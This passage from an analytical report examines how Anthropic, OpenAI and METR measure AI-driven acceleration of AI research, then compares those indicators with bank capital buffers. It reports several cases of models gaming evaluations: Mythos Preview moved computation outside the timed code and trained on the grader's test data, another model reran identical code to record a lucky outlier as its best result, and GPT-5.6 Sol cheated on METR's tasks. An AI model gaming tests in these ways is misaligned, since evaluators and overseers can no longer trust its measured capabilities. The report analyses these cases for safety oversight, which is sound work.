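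Anthropic also argues that the slope measures past progress, while the threshold concerns future progress. The rise to Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier models, and nobody had yet seen how Mythos Preview would affect the next ones. This is correct, but it is a poor reason to think the company is below the threshold. If earlier models had already doubled the pace, the feedback loop would have started before Mythos Preview existed, and a more capable model would hardly slow it down. The argument does show that the AECI cannot detect a new model's effect on research until that model has helped to build another one.

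The third reason concerns the fourfold productivity gain. Anthropic combined it with an estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output and got an overall speed-up of less than 2. It added that a doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. It did not publish the estimate, but its rough size follows from these two figures if the response has a constant elasticity ε:

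speed-up = (productivity gain)^ε.

If doubling the rate of progress takes a 40-fold productivity gain, then 40^ε = 2, and the elasticity ε is about 0.19. A fourfold gain then makes progress 4^0.19, or about 1.3, times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, however, the same gain would double the rate of progress. The lower value is plausible while compute limits how many ideas a company can test, but the elasticity would rise if AI systems also learned to choose better experiments. Survey error probably strengthens the argument, since METR suspects that staff overestimated their productivity gains, and a smaller gain implies a smaller speed-up.

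Finally, Anthropic followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Each time the contribution was real, but smaller than first thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. These checks help guard against overstating the model's contributions. But, as Anthropic acknowledges, it mainly checked claims that the model had done something impressive. It would not have found contributions that nobody noticed.

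Anthropic describes the four reasons as independent, but the first and the last both depend on what its own staff remember about who did what. Together, the four reasons make an AI-attributable doubling in early 2026 unlikely, but they do not measure AI's share of the progress, which is the quantity the threshold uses. Anthropic conceded that it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

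### A one-time jump

If a human discovery produced the jump, the trend should have returned to its old slope from a higher starting point. A feedback loop would have kept making the trend steeper. Later models provide a first test of these two explanations.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the AI research capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 were on the expected trend line. Claude Opus 5 came next, then Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the jump at Mythos Preview had been "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". Mythos 5.1 was above the old trend line by about the same margin as the other recent models in its class.

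These are the scores from the September calculation. The last column gives the width of each interval in months of progress, assuming the slope before Mythos Preview was 13.6 points a year.

| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Width of interval in points | Width in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
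| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 10.8 | 9.5 |

The assumed slope is consistent with the published scale. Anthropic sets Claude Sonnet 3.5, released in June 2024, at 130 points, and Mythos 5.1 scored about 32 points higher a little over 26 months later. Scores therefore rose by an average of 14.5 points a year, including the jump, so the slope before the jump was probably somewhat lower.

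At this slope, Mythos 5.1's interval spans about nine and a half months of progress. The true uncertainty may be larger. Anthropic calculates the intervals by repeating the fit 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two selections share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would if each fit used entirely new benchmarks. For a simple average, they would vary only half as much.

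Such wide intervals make it hard to confirm quickly that the jump was a one-off. Mythos 5.1 appeared just under five months after the Mythos Preview card. If the pace had doubled in April and stayed doubled, Mythos 5.1 would have scored about 5.5 points higher than at the old pace. Adding 5.5 points to its reported score gives 167.5, which is still within that score's interval.

Comparing models with each other is more informative than looking at a single score, because a benchmark that overstates one Claude model's capability often overstates the next one's too. From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, the AECI rose by 2.5 points in roughly three months, or about 10 points a year. At a doubled pace, it would have risen by nearly 7 points in those three months. The later models' scores therefore support Anthropic's view that the pace did not stay doubled, and they make the human-discovery explanation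 more credible than it was in April. They do not rule out a case that version 3.4 omits, in which AI systems maintain the old pace while other sources of progress weaken.

Refitting adds a smaller error. Anthropic notes that new AECI values do not exactly match those in its earlier reports, but that the shifts are well within the error bars. This is not very reassuring, because the error bars are wide. A downward shift of 1.4 points would stay well within them, yet it would remove more than a month of measured progress and exceed the 1.25-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. A refit that moves all models by the same amount does not affect the slope ratio, but uneven shifts near the end of the series can change it.

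A ratio of 2.1 in one month could become 1.9 after the next update, without any change in the models or the pace of research. It would then be unclear which calculation counts for a fixed trigger. The policy does not mention the AECI, so Anthropic does not have to resolve this.

### The research tests that models outgrew

Before it introduced the AECI, Anthropic relied mainly on a set of automated research tasks. They were rule-out tests: a model that failed them could hardly accelerate AI research. Several had cut-offs expressed in the hours a skilled person would need for the same result. Three had a cut-off equivalent to 40 hours of work:

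| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 40-hour cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of a kernel | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | below 5.3 |
| Complex compiler tests passed | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% |

The task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip. A 200-fold speed-up counts as equivalent to eight hours of human work. Opus 4.6 reached 190× with the standard *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and organises its work. With an experimental scaffold, it reached 427×, well above the 40-hour cut-off and better than Mythos Preview did with the standard one. Changing the scaffold alone therefore moved Opus 4.6's result from the equivalent of less than a working day of skilled work to more than a working week. A trigger set at either cut-off would have needed to specify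 the scaffold, and attackers or the company's own researchers could still have used a better one.

Opus 4.6 also scored worse than its predecessor on all three tasks in the table, but did about twice as well on another task, speeding up the training of a language model. Some scores changed when Anthropic retested Opus 4.6 after finding a bug that had restricted models to a fifth of the text they could process at once.

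Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen in these tests before. In the language-model training task, it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded the runs that its checks flagged, and people reviewed every top-scoring run. Otherwise, the scores would have risen because the model had become better at deceiving the grader.

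By April the tests could no longer rule anything out, because Mythos Preview had passed the four- and eight-hour cut-offs on every task that had them and two of the three 40-hour cut-offs. Anthropic reported the results only to compare models, and by September it had stopped running the tests for new models.

Anthropic's newer test, CoBench, uses problems that the company's engineers have solved. The model gets a past snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents, and must find the root cause of a problem. Another model grades the answer against the cause that the engineers found. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and possibly much more. Recent models score below this, so CoBench can still be used to rule out that a model meets the first half of the threshold.

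CoBench is closer to real work than the kernel task, but its scores are not stable either. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Opus 5, possibly because it ran shorter investigations, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Diagnosing a known fault is also only part of research, so a model could score 85% and still be poor at deciding what to study.

### What the staff think

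Because the automated tests were saturated, Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview depended most on how the model performed in everyday work. After talking to employees and watching the research, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. Anthropic admits that outsiders cannot easily check this judgement.

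The system card describes some of the model's failures. While writing a technical tutorial, the model made four factual errors that the user had to catch, some of them after the user had asked it to check its facts. In an optimisation task, it ran about 160 further experiments, most of them reruns of identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best result. But outside testers also found real progress. Given an unpublished machine-learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of its five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to do the same work. They warned that the problem was unusually easy for an AI system because it gave clear and fast feedback.

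Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Even if the 18 were a random sample, one positive answer would be compatible with anywhere from almost none to about 27% of all staff holding that view.

Anthropic suspected that the number of positive answers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as happened after the previous survey, but this time it did not hold the discussions. Such discussions can clear up misunderstandings about what "replace" means, but they can also bias the result if the company questions only the people who gave the more alarming answer, or if employees realise which answer would be convenient.

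METR had already criticised an earlier survey of this kind when it reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found the survey too small, its questions too coarse and its framing unsuitable, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, and a single answer can noticeably change the result of a small survey.

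METR objected more broadly that the report paid too little attention to the period before full automation, when AI systems could speed up research considerably while people still did part of the work. The survey question was about replacing a researcher, which is relevant mainly to the first half of the threshold and provides little evidence about acceleration.

METR found that the evidence in the report did not support Anthropic's conclusion, and said it would probably have rejected that conclusion on that evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests had found the model incapable of such research, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a key field. Anthropic's judgement was therefore probably right, but the survey in its report was not enough to show that. METR recommended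 larger surveys with more detailed answer options, and indicators that give earlier warning.

METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few of its own tests. The model did markedly better than other recent Claude models at a contest in training a small language model quickly on a limited budget, which METR considered consistent with an above-trend gain in some research skills. The model remained below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual argument. METR tentatively concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, though it would noticeably speed up researchers. METR said it was not checking whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

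### Indicators that lag behind

The August 2026 risk report rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but with less confidence than earlier reports, partly because the most concrete tests had become saturated and partly because Anthropic saw "early signs of potential acceleration". Anthropic acknowledged that its indicators lag somewhat, so it would have difficulty measuring a very recent speed-up. It repeated this in September for Mythos 5.1.

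Part of the lag arises because the AECI gets a new point only when Anthropic has a new model to score, and it takes several points to distinguish a change in slope from the error in any one of them. Tracing a gain to its source takes even longer. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its view of who had contributed what changed over time.

A lag in measurement does more harm when progress is accelerating, which is what the threshold is meant to detect. If the pace of progress doubles and Anthropic takes six months to notice, AI capabilities will have advanced as much as they would have in a year at the old pace. If the feedback loop has already begun to strengthen, they will have advanced further. The security research and monitoring that the policy links to this threshold also take time to put in place.

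Anthropic says it has other measures of how much AI speeds up its research, including many of its leading indicators, but it considers many of these measures sensitive and removed them from the public August report. It says they show no sustained doubling attributable to AI. Outsiders can only partly check the AECI, because most of its benchmarks are internal, and they have to take Anthropic's word for the removed indicators. The policy requires a full external review of a heavily redacted report only after Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. Before then, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review, a power it gained in April 2026.

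## OpenAI's fivefold threshold and the proposal to use METR's time horizon instead

OpenAI sets its threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research at a fivefold acceleration, higher than Anthropic's doubling. OpenAI's framework does not explain how to measure that acceleration. One published critique proposes replacing the threshold with the time horizon that METR, an outside organisation, already measures. But in June 2026 METR obtained three values for the same OpenAI model, from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

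### What the framework requires

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if, relative to 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then have stronger security controls in place.

The Critical level means fully automated AI research. Its leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". Its lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". The framework's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, and its example of the shortened time is four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If a model meets either condition, OpenAI must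 halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

This wording may change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. OpenAI had apparently not published a new version by the end of November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced the company's first Critical designation, for cybersecurity, on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 framework. OpenAI had said in that framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level.

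### No unit of improvement

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against the threshold, pointing out that the framework doesn't define a generational improvement, gives no method for deciding whether progress in two periods is equivalent, and doesn't specify how long "several months" is.

The missing definition changes the result in the framework's own example, the step from o1 to o3. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025. The step took 14 weeks if it ended with the announcement and 31 weeks if it ended with the release. A fifth of that is just under three weeks or just over six, respectively. A company that produced a new generation every five weeks would therefore meet the threshold if the step is measured to o3's release, but not if it is measured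 to the announcement.

The post also questions whether anyone could distinguish a fivefold acceleration from measurement error, citing Ho and colleagues' estimate of progress in training algorithms, which ranges from about 5 to 14 months per doubling. This somewhat overstates the problem. If the old and new pace were each this uncertain, with independent errors, a measured ratio of 5 would be compatible with a true ratio between about 2 and 11, so it would still show that progress had sped up. But Ho and colleagues used more than a decade of models, and a few months of data would give a much wider range.

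The framework requires the model to have caused the faster progress, so even a perfect measurement of the pace would not be enough to show that the threshold had been met. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post of November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports that the company's progress on one internal measure accelerated steeply that year. He attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation. He doesn't give a figure for either part or explain how he separated them. As with Anthropic's threshold, whether OpenAI's is met would depend on that attribution.

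The leading indicator avoids the problem of attribution but is no easier to measure. OpenAI names no test for a superhuman research scientist. AI models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, and according to the critique, the framework gives no criterion for telling such a model from a superhuman scientist. Yet under its own rules, OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it can build or adopt tests for it, and self-improvement is supposed to have met that condition.

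### How much progress comes before the alarm

According to the critique, the lagging indicator would be triggered only after roughly three years' worth of progress, assuming that "several months" means six and that the pace jumps immediately from normal to fivefold and stays there.

On those assumptions, six months at five times the normal pace equals 30 months, or two and a half years, of normal progress. Reaching three years would take a little over seven months. If "several months" meant three, the total would be 15 months of normal progress. In OpenAI's terms, six months at one generation every four weeks would bring six or seven improvements, each as large as the step from o1 to o3.

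However, assuming a sudden jump leaves out the progress made while the pace builds up. If the pace rose steadily from normal to fivefold over a year, it would average three times normal, and that year would add another three years' worth of progress. The total before the trigger fired would then be five and a half years' worth. The critique's figure is slightly too high for the scenario it describes but probably too low for a gradual acceleration.

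The security controls at the High level should come earlier, and OpenAI promises extra safeguards during development for models it forecasts will reach Critical. Neither provision requires a halt. To halt early enough, OpenAI would have to recognise a superhuman research agent before the agent had sped up several generations of models, and OpenAI has not said how it would do this.

### OpenAI's case for its wording

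The framework explains why there are two levels but not why the factor is five. The High level marks the point at which self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and by then OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at the Critical level. On this view, the Critical threshold can be hard to reach because most of the preparation happens before it.

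OpenAI also never meant to decide by the numbers alone. Automated tests have pre-set scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then considers all the evidence and can ask for more detailed studies. It makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In August 2026 OpenAI described the framework as a guide for identifying progress in capability and planning what to do about it. Vague units are less of a problem for that purpose than they would be if a score triggered safety measures automatically.

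A fivefold threshold, together with the requirement that the pace persist for months, would also prevent many false alarms from noise, an advantage OpenAI doesn't mention. Most of the range of Anthropic's slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview was above 2, but none of it reached 5. However, a fivefold threshold would also delay the alarm, and for a self-reinforcing process a late alarm is more dangerous than a false one.

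These arguments justify a high Critical threshold only if the earlier milestone, High, works. But High is no easier to measure. Nobody has a standard method for comparing a model with a mid-career engineer, and the surveys Anthropic used for a similar purpose were too small and too coarse to settle the question.

### The competitor clause

The framework's section on marginal risk allows OpenAI to lower its required safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The critique calls this clause an escape hatch. Fortune (2025) took the clause to mean that OpenAI might release a model posing critical risk once a rival had released a similar one, and reported that safety experts were divided over the revised framework.

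To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the competitor has acted, and must itself judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information that supports this claim.

The reasoning behind the clause is stronger for weapons than for self-improvement. If a model that can help build a known biological weapon is already freely available, a second one with somewhat better safeguards may add little danger. Automated AI research is dangerous mainly because people could lose control of the system doing it, and a second company running such a system adds a second chance of that. If each company had a 5% chance of losing control, independently of the other, the chance that at least one would is almost 10%. If OpenAI assesses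 the risk honestly, it should therefore rarely be able to use the clause for self-improvement. OpenAI could also hardly confirm that a competitor had automated its research, because the work would take place mostly inside that company.

OpenAI has since argued for rules that would make such a clause less necessary. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that pausing training and evaluation of the company's most capable models in September 2026 hurt OpenAI's competitive position. They want shared standards so that more cautious developers are not at a disadvantage.

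### The proposed replacement

The critique instead proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, with an independent body making the decision. Two months is about how long a good human researcher might need, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts. The critique says the number is somewhat arbitrary and may even be too permissive, but its argument depends more on developers committing in advance to something concrete.

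The demand for an independent body responds to a gap in OpenAI's testing. According to the critique, outside organisations evaluated GPT-5.5's biological and cyber capabilities for its system card, but none evaluated its capacity for self-improvement. OpenAI now supports a greater role for outsiders in principle. Its public policy agenda calls for CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, to prioritise monitoring progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, also calls for common international measurements. The post says that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

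A time horizon has two practical advantages over an acceleration ratio. It measures a level of capability, so one result is enough and nobody has to reconstruct how fast AI progressed in 2024. It also measures that capability the same way whether people or AI systems produced it, so the result doesn't depend on the company's account of who did what.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. If nobody has completed a task under these conditions, METR estimates how long it would take a professional. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR records the share of attempts that succeed.

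Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that runs between 100% and 0%, to this relationship:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*))),

where *t* is the human time for the task and *b* describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon: when *t* equals *H*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The formula has the same form as the one behind Anthropic's AECI, with the logarithm of human working time taking the place of a benchmark's estimated difficulty. This gives the scale a unit that people can understand.

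A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, though the model itself may finish them in minutes. The horizon is much shorter if the model must succeed more often. With *b* = 0.6, for example, a 50% horizon of 12 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours.

The time horizon is still an indirect indicator of automated research. METR needs tasks with clear instructions and a result it can score, while much of a researcher's work is choosing a question and recognising when an approach is not worth pursuing. A model could therefore reach a two-month time horizon on METR's tasks without being able to write the kind of conference paper that inspired the threshold. Training on well-specified software tasks could widen the gap between a model's time horizon and its ability to do research.

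### Revised values and too few long tasks

METR has revised its past time horizon estimates more than once. In January 2026 it introduced a larger set of tasks, and its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, rose from about 2.3 hours to about 3.6. In March it corrected an error in its statistical modelling, and the correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

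The scarcity of long tasks is a harder problem. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version took people more than eight hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could report only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The test is close to saturation, although the horizon has no maximum.

An invented example shows why long horizons are so uncertain. Suppose a model's horizon is estimated from 30 tasks of about 16 hours each, the model solves 70% of them, and *b* is known to be 0.6. The formula gives a horizon of 43 hours. With 30 tasks, the success rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The horizon would be 28 hours at a success rate of 62% and 69 hours at 78%. In practice *b* is also uncertain, and it affects the result more the further the horizon lies beyond the longest tasks.

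A trigger at two months would require tasks of about that length, and preferably some longer ones. Two months of full-time work is about 333 hours, some 20 times the length up to which METR trusts its results. Three people each completing 30 such tasks would together need about 30,000 hours, or 15 years of full-time work. METR could save money by estimating how long the tasks take instead, but the threshold would then depend on those estimates.

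### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks in METR's June 2026 evaluation, as Claude Mythos Preview had in Anthropic's research tests. Depending on how METR treated these runs, it estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. It considers none of these estimates robust.

The lowest value comes from counting cheating as failure, and the highest from counting it as success. Counting it as failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it has not done. Leaving such runs out would be neutral only if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. If it cheated mostly when it was stuck, the remaining runs would make it look too capable.

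For a trigger about automated research, counting the cheating runs as failures seems to fit the purpose best, since a system that fakes results cannot reliably build its own successor. METR later doubted that Claude Mythos 5.1 could reliably automate research projects of several weeks, which also makes the highest value hard to believe, though "reliably" is a stricter standard than succeeding half the time. But counting cheating as failure can hide a dangerous ability, and it would give a developer an incentive not to train the cheating out of a model that was close to the threshold.

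METR had published no newer time horizon by early September 2026, and the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol still best illustrate how the proposed trigger would behave.

### How far away two months would be

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a model frontier that starts at *H* hours reaches 333 hours after

*d* × log₂(333 / *H*)

months. With one doubling every four months, which is close to several recent estimates, GPT-5.6 Sol's three values give very different dates:

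| Time horizon in June 2026 | Doublings needed | Months until the threshold | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 4.9 | 19.5 | early 2028 |
| 71 hours | 2.2 | 8.9 | March 2027 |
| 270 hours | 0.3 | 1.2 | summer 2026 |

The last row is an upper limit on the waiting time because METR's value was *more than* 270 hours, so the model might already have passed the threshold when METR tested it. With the same evidence, a halt would have been due by the summer of 2026 under one scoring rule, while the industry would have until early 2028 under another.

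By comparison, the modelling error that METR corrected in March hardly matters. Lowering a horizon by 20% delays reaching the threshold by 1.3 months, or about a third of a doubling (log₂(1 / 0.8)). The January change of tasks, which raised GPT-5's value by more than half, brings the date forward by about two and a half months. The choice of how to score cheating shifts it by more than 18 months.

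The assumed doubling time adds less uncertainty than the scoring rule does. In METR's January data, the doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days, which would make the first date in the table about five months earlier.

A rule that set the threshold at "two months" would be open to dispute unless it specified working time or calendar time. The critique's forecast, based on a doubling every three and a half months, puts the threshold roughly two years away. Starting from 11.3 hours, that doubling time gives about two years if two months means every hour on the calendar, roughly 1,460, but about 17 months if it means 333 working hours. The two readings are more than two doublings apart. METR counts working time, so the shorter figure is probably the right one.

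These problems don't make the time horizon a worse indicator than OpenAI's fivefold acceleration. METR publishes its method and its doubts, so outsiders can see that the three values differ and why. OpenAI would make similar choices internally when applying its threshold. Still, if a single number is to trigger a halt, the scoring rule, the version of the task set and the definition of the unit would have to be fixed before anyone knew the result. The task set would also need longer tasks, or the independent body would have to order a costly halt based on an extrapolation.

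### Perplexity as another candidate

OpenAI has meanwhile proposed an indicator of its own. In November 2026 Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. For each token, the model assigns a probability to the one that actually comes next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

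*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(correct token),

where *N* is the number of tokens. A lower value means better predictions. Pachocki gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If he uses natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. At about 0.76, or 47%, a newer model began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

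Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete safety milestone. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written chain of thought. Altman and Brockman also want the requirements at the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

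Perplexity would avoid some problems with time horizons. Measuring it requires no human volunteers, a large text sample leaves very little noise, and a model cannot raise its score by deceiving a grader, provided the text has stayed out of its training data. It also doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes another commentator who prefers it to compute because it also captures gains from more efficient training.

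But Pachocki himself lists serious weaknesses. Companies train and test on different data, so their values are hard to compare. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal codebase. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's AI chief also objected that the values are hard to compare. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

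Equal steps in perplexity also don't represent equal progress. Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so the score has an unknown floor. Suppose a model improves from 0.76 to 0.69. If the floor is 0.60, it has removed 44% of the avoidable error, but if the floor is 0.30, it has removed only 15%. Near the floor, small improvements may bring large gains in capability, so a limit that looks only slightly different from a safe one could allow too much capability.

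Perplexity's most important weakness as a trigger is that it reflects only pre-training. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, so perplexity might hardly change between o1 and o3, OpenAI's own example of a generation. A developer at the limit could also make its model more capable without setting off the trigger by spending its compute on reinforcement learning instead of improving the base model. For such reasons, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, but it has not said which ones or what should happen when the results conflict.

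## Bank capital buffers tied to the credit-to-GDP gap

Banking supervisors also rely on an indicator that they know can mislead, the *credit-to-GDP gap*. It measures how far the ratio of borrowing to national output (GDP) has risen above its long-run trend. When the gap is large, supervisors can make banks hold extra capital, which the banks may draw on in a crisis. Estimates of the gap change a great deal when they are recalculated later, but in real time the gap has been one of the better warnings of banking crises. Unlike OpenAI with perplexity, supervisors have published how to calculate the gap, what action it should lead to, and who decides when other evidence conflicts with it.

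### From the gap to the buffer

A bank's capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs its losses. Regulators set the minimum as a percentage of *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. A bank that comes close to the minimum in a crisis tends to cut its lending, which harms borrowers and can lead to further losses. To prevent this, banks build up a *countercyclical capital buffer* while credit is growing unusually fast, and supervisors release it in a crisis.

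The target condition is a build-up of risk across the whole banking system. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), the work of an international group of supervisors, gives a formula for the indicator:

gap = (credit / GDP × 100) − trend.

Credit here means all borrowing by households and non-financial companies, including from lenders other than banks. Banks therefore cannot lower the indicator by moving loans to other lenders.

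The guide for the buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets from a gap of 10. In between, it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.

A gap of 6 percentage points gives a buffer of 1.25%, so a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €1.25 billion of capital. If new data later lower the estimated gap for the same quarter to 2 points, the formula gives a buffer of zero, but the bank will already have raised the capital based on the earlier estimate.

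Because the buffer rises in a straight line with the gap, small measurement errors change it only slightly. One point of gap changes the buffer by about 0.3% of risk-weighted assets, and a gap just above the lower threshold requires almost nothing. If the buffer instead jumped from zero to 2.5% at a gap of 6, an error of a tenth of a point could decide whether banks needed the whole buffer or none of it. The gradual increase offers much less protection against large errors, such as the four-point revision in the example.

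The committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 by looking at past crises. It wanted the buffer to start growing at least two to three years before a crisis and to reach its maximum before a major one. In Britain, the gap passed 2 in the third quarter of 2004 and reached 10 two years later, a year before the crisis of 2007. As with the Sahm rule, the thresholds performed well here partly because the committee used this crisis, among others, to choose them.

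### Why the end of the trend moves

Nobody can observe the trend. Supervisors estimate it with the *Hodrick-Prescott filter*, a standard statistical method that looks for a smooth line close to the data. If *c* is the credit-to-GDP ratio and *μ* the trend, the filter chooses the values of *μ* that minimise

Σ(*c*ₜ − *μ*ₜ)² + *λ* Σ[(*μ*ₜ₊₁ − *μ*ₜ) − (*μ*ₜ − *μ*ₜ₋₁)]².

The first sum grows as the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows as the trend bends. *λ* sets the weight on the second sum. Economists usually set it at 1,600 for quarterly data on the business cycle. The Basel Committee assumes that credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles, so it uses 400,000, which lets the trend bend very little.

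In the middle of a series, the filter can use data from before and after each point. At the end it has only earlier data, so it cannot distinguish the start of a temporary boom from a lasting change in how much people borrow. Later data help to distinguish the two, and the filter then revises its estimates of the trend for past quarters.

*Measuring the Credit Gap*, a critique of the method, finds that the Basel trend is almost the same as a straight line for data series of the usual length. An invented example with a straight-line trend shows how far the estimated gap can move. Suppose the ratio is 100 for nine years and 109.2 in the tenth. The best-fitting line passes through 103.2 in year ten, so the gap is 6. In year eleven the ratio rises to 118.3. The new line is steeper and passes through 107.2 in year ten, so the gap for that year falls to 2, although nobody has corrected the data.

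However, the gap for year eleven is 10, which gives the maximum buffer. The estimate for year ten fell because the boom continued and the filter treated part of it as trend. If a banking crisis followed in year twelve, the original estimate of 6 would have been more useful than the revised one.

Anthropic's slope ratio also depends heavily on the newest points in a series, and a later model's score can change it in much the same way.

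### The size of the revisions in the United States

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared the US gap that supervisors would have calculated each quarter from 1980 to 2010 with the gap for the same quarter calculated from all the data to the end of 2010. With the Basel setting, the root-mean-square revision was 5.4 percentage points, while the final gap had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Where the guide raises the buffer in line with the gap, a 5.4-point error changes the buffer by 1.7% of risk-weighted assets, about two thirds of its full range.

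Revisions to the credit and GDP data explained little of the change in the estimated gap. The 63 editions of the data that Edge and Meisenzahl used, published since 1995, differed only slightly. The gap changed almost entirely because the end of the trend was re-estimated as later data arrived. Waiting a year would not have helped much, because the typical revision within the first year was only 1.5 points. Most of the correction came after banks would already have had to raise the capital.

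The errors were mostly false alarms. Edge and Meisenzahl counted a gap as high if it was in the top tenth of the values estimated up to that point. Only 40% of the quarters that counted as high in real time still did in the final data. Real-time estimates had identified 91% of the quarters that were high in the final data.

Several of the false alarms fell between 2001 and 2003, when the economy was weak. Edge and Meisenzahl estimated that a 2% buffer imposed at the end of 2001 would have reduced bank lending by between $45 billion and $141 billion. At the upper estimate, inflation-adjusted lending would have shrunk in the year after the recession instead of staying flat. They concluded that the gap is a poor basis for policy, though they did not try to measure the buffer's benefits.

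### Whether the gap still predicted crises

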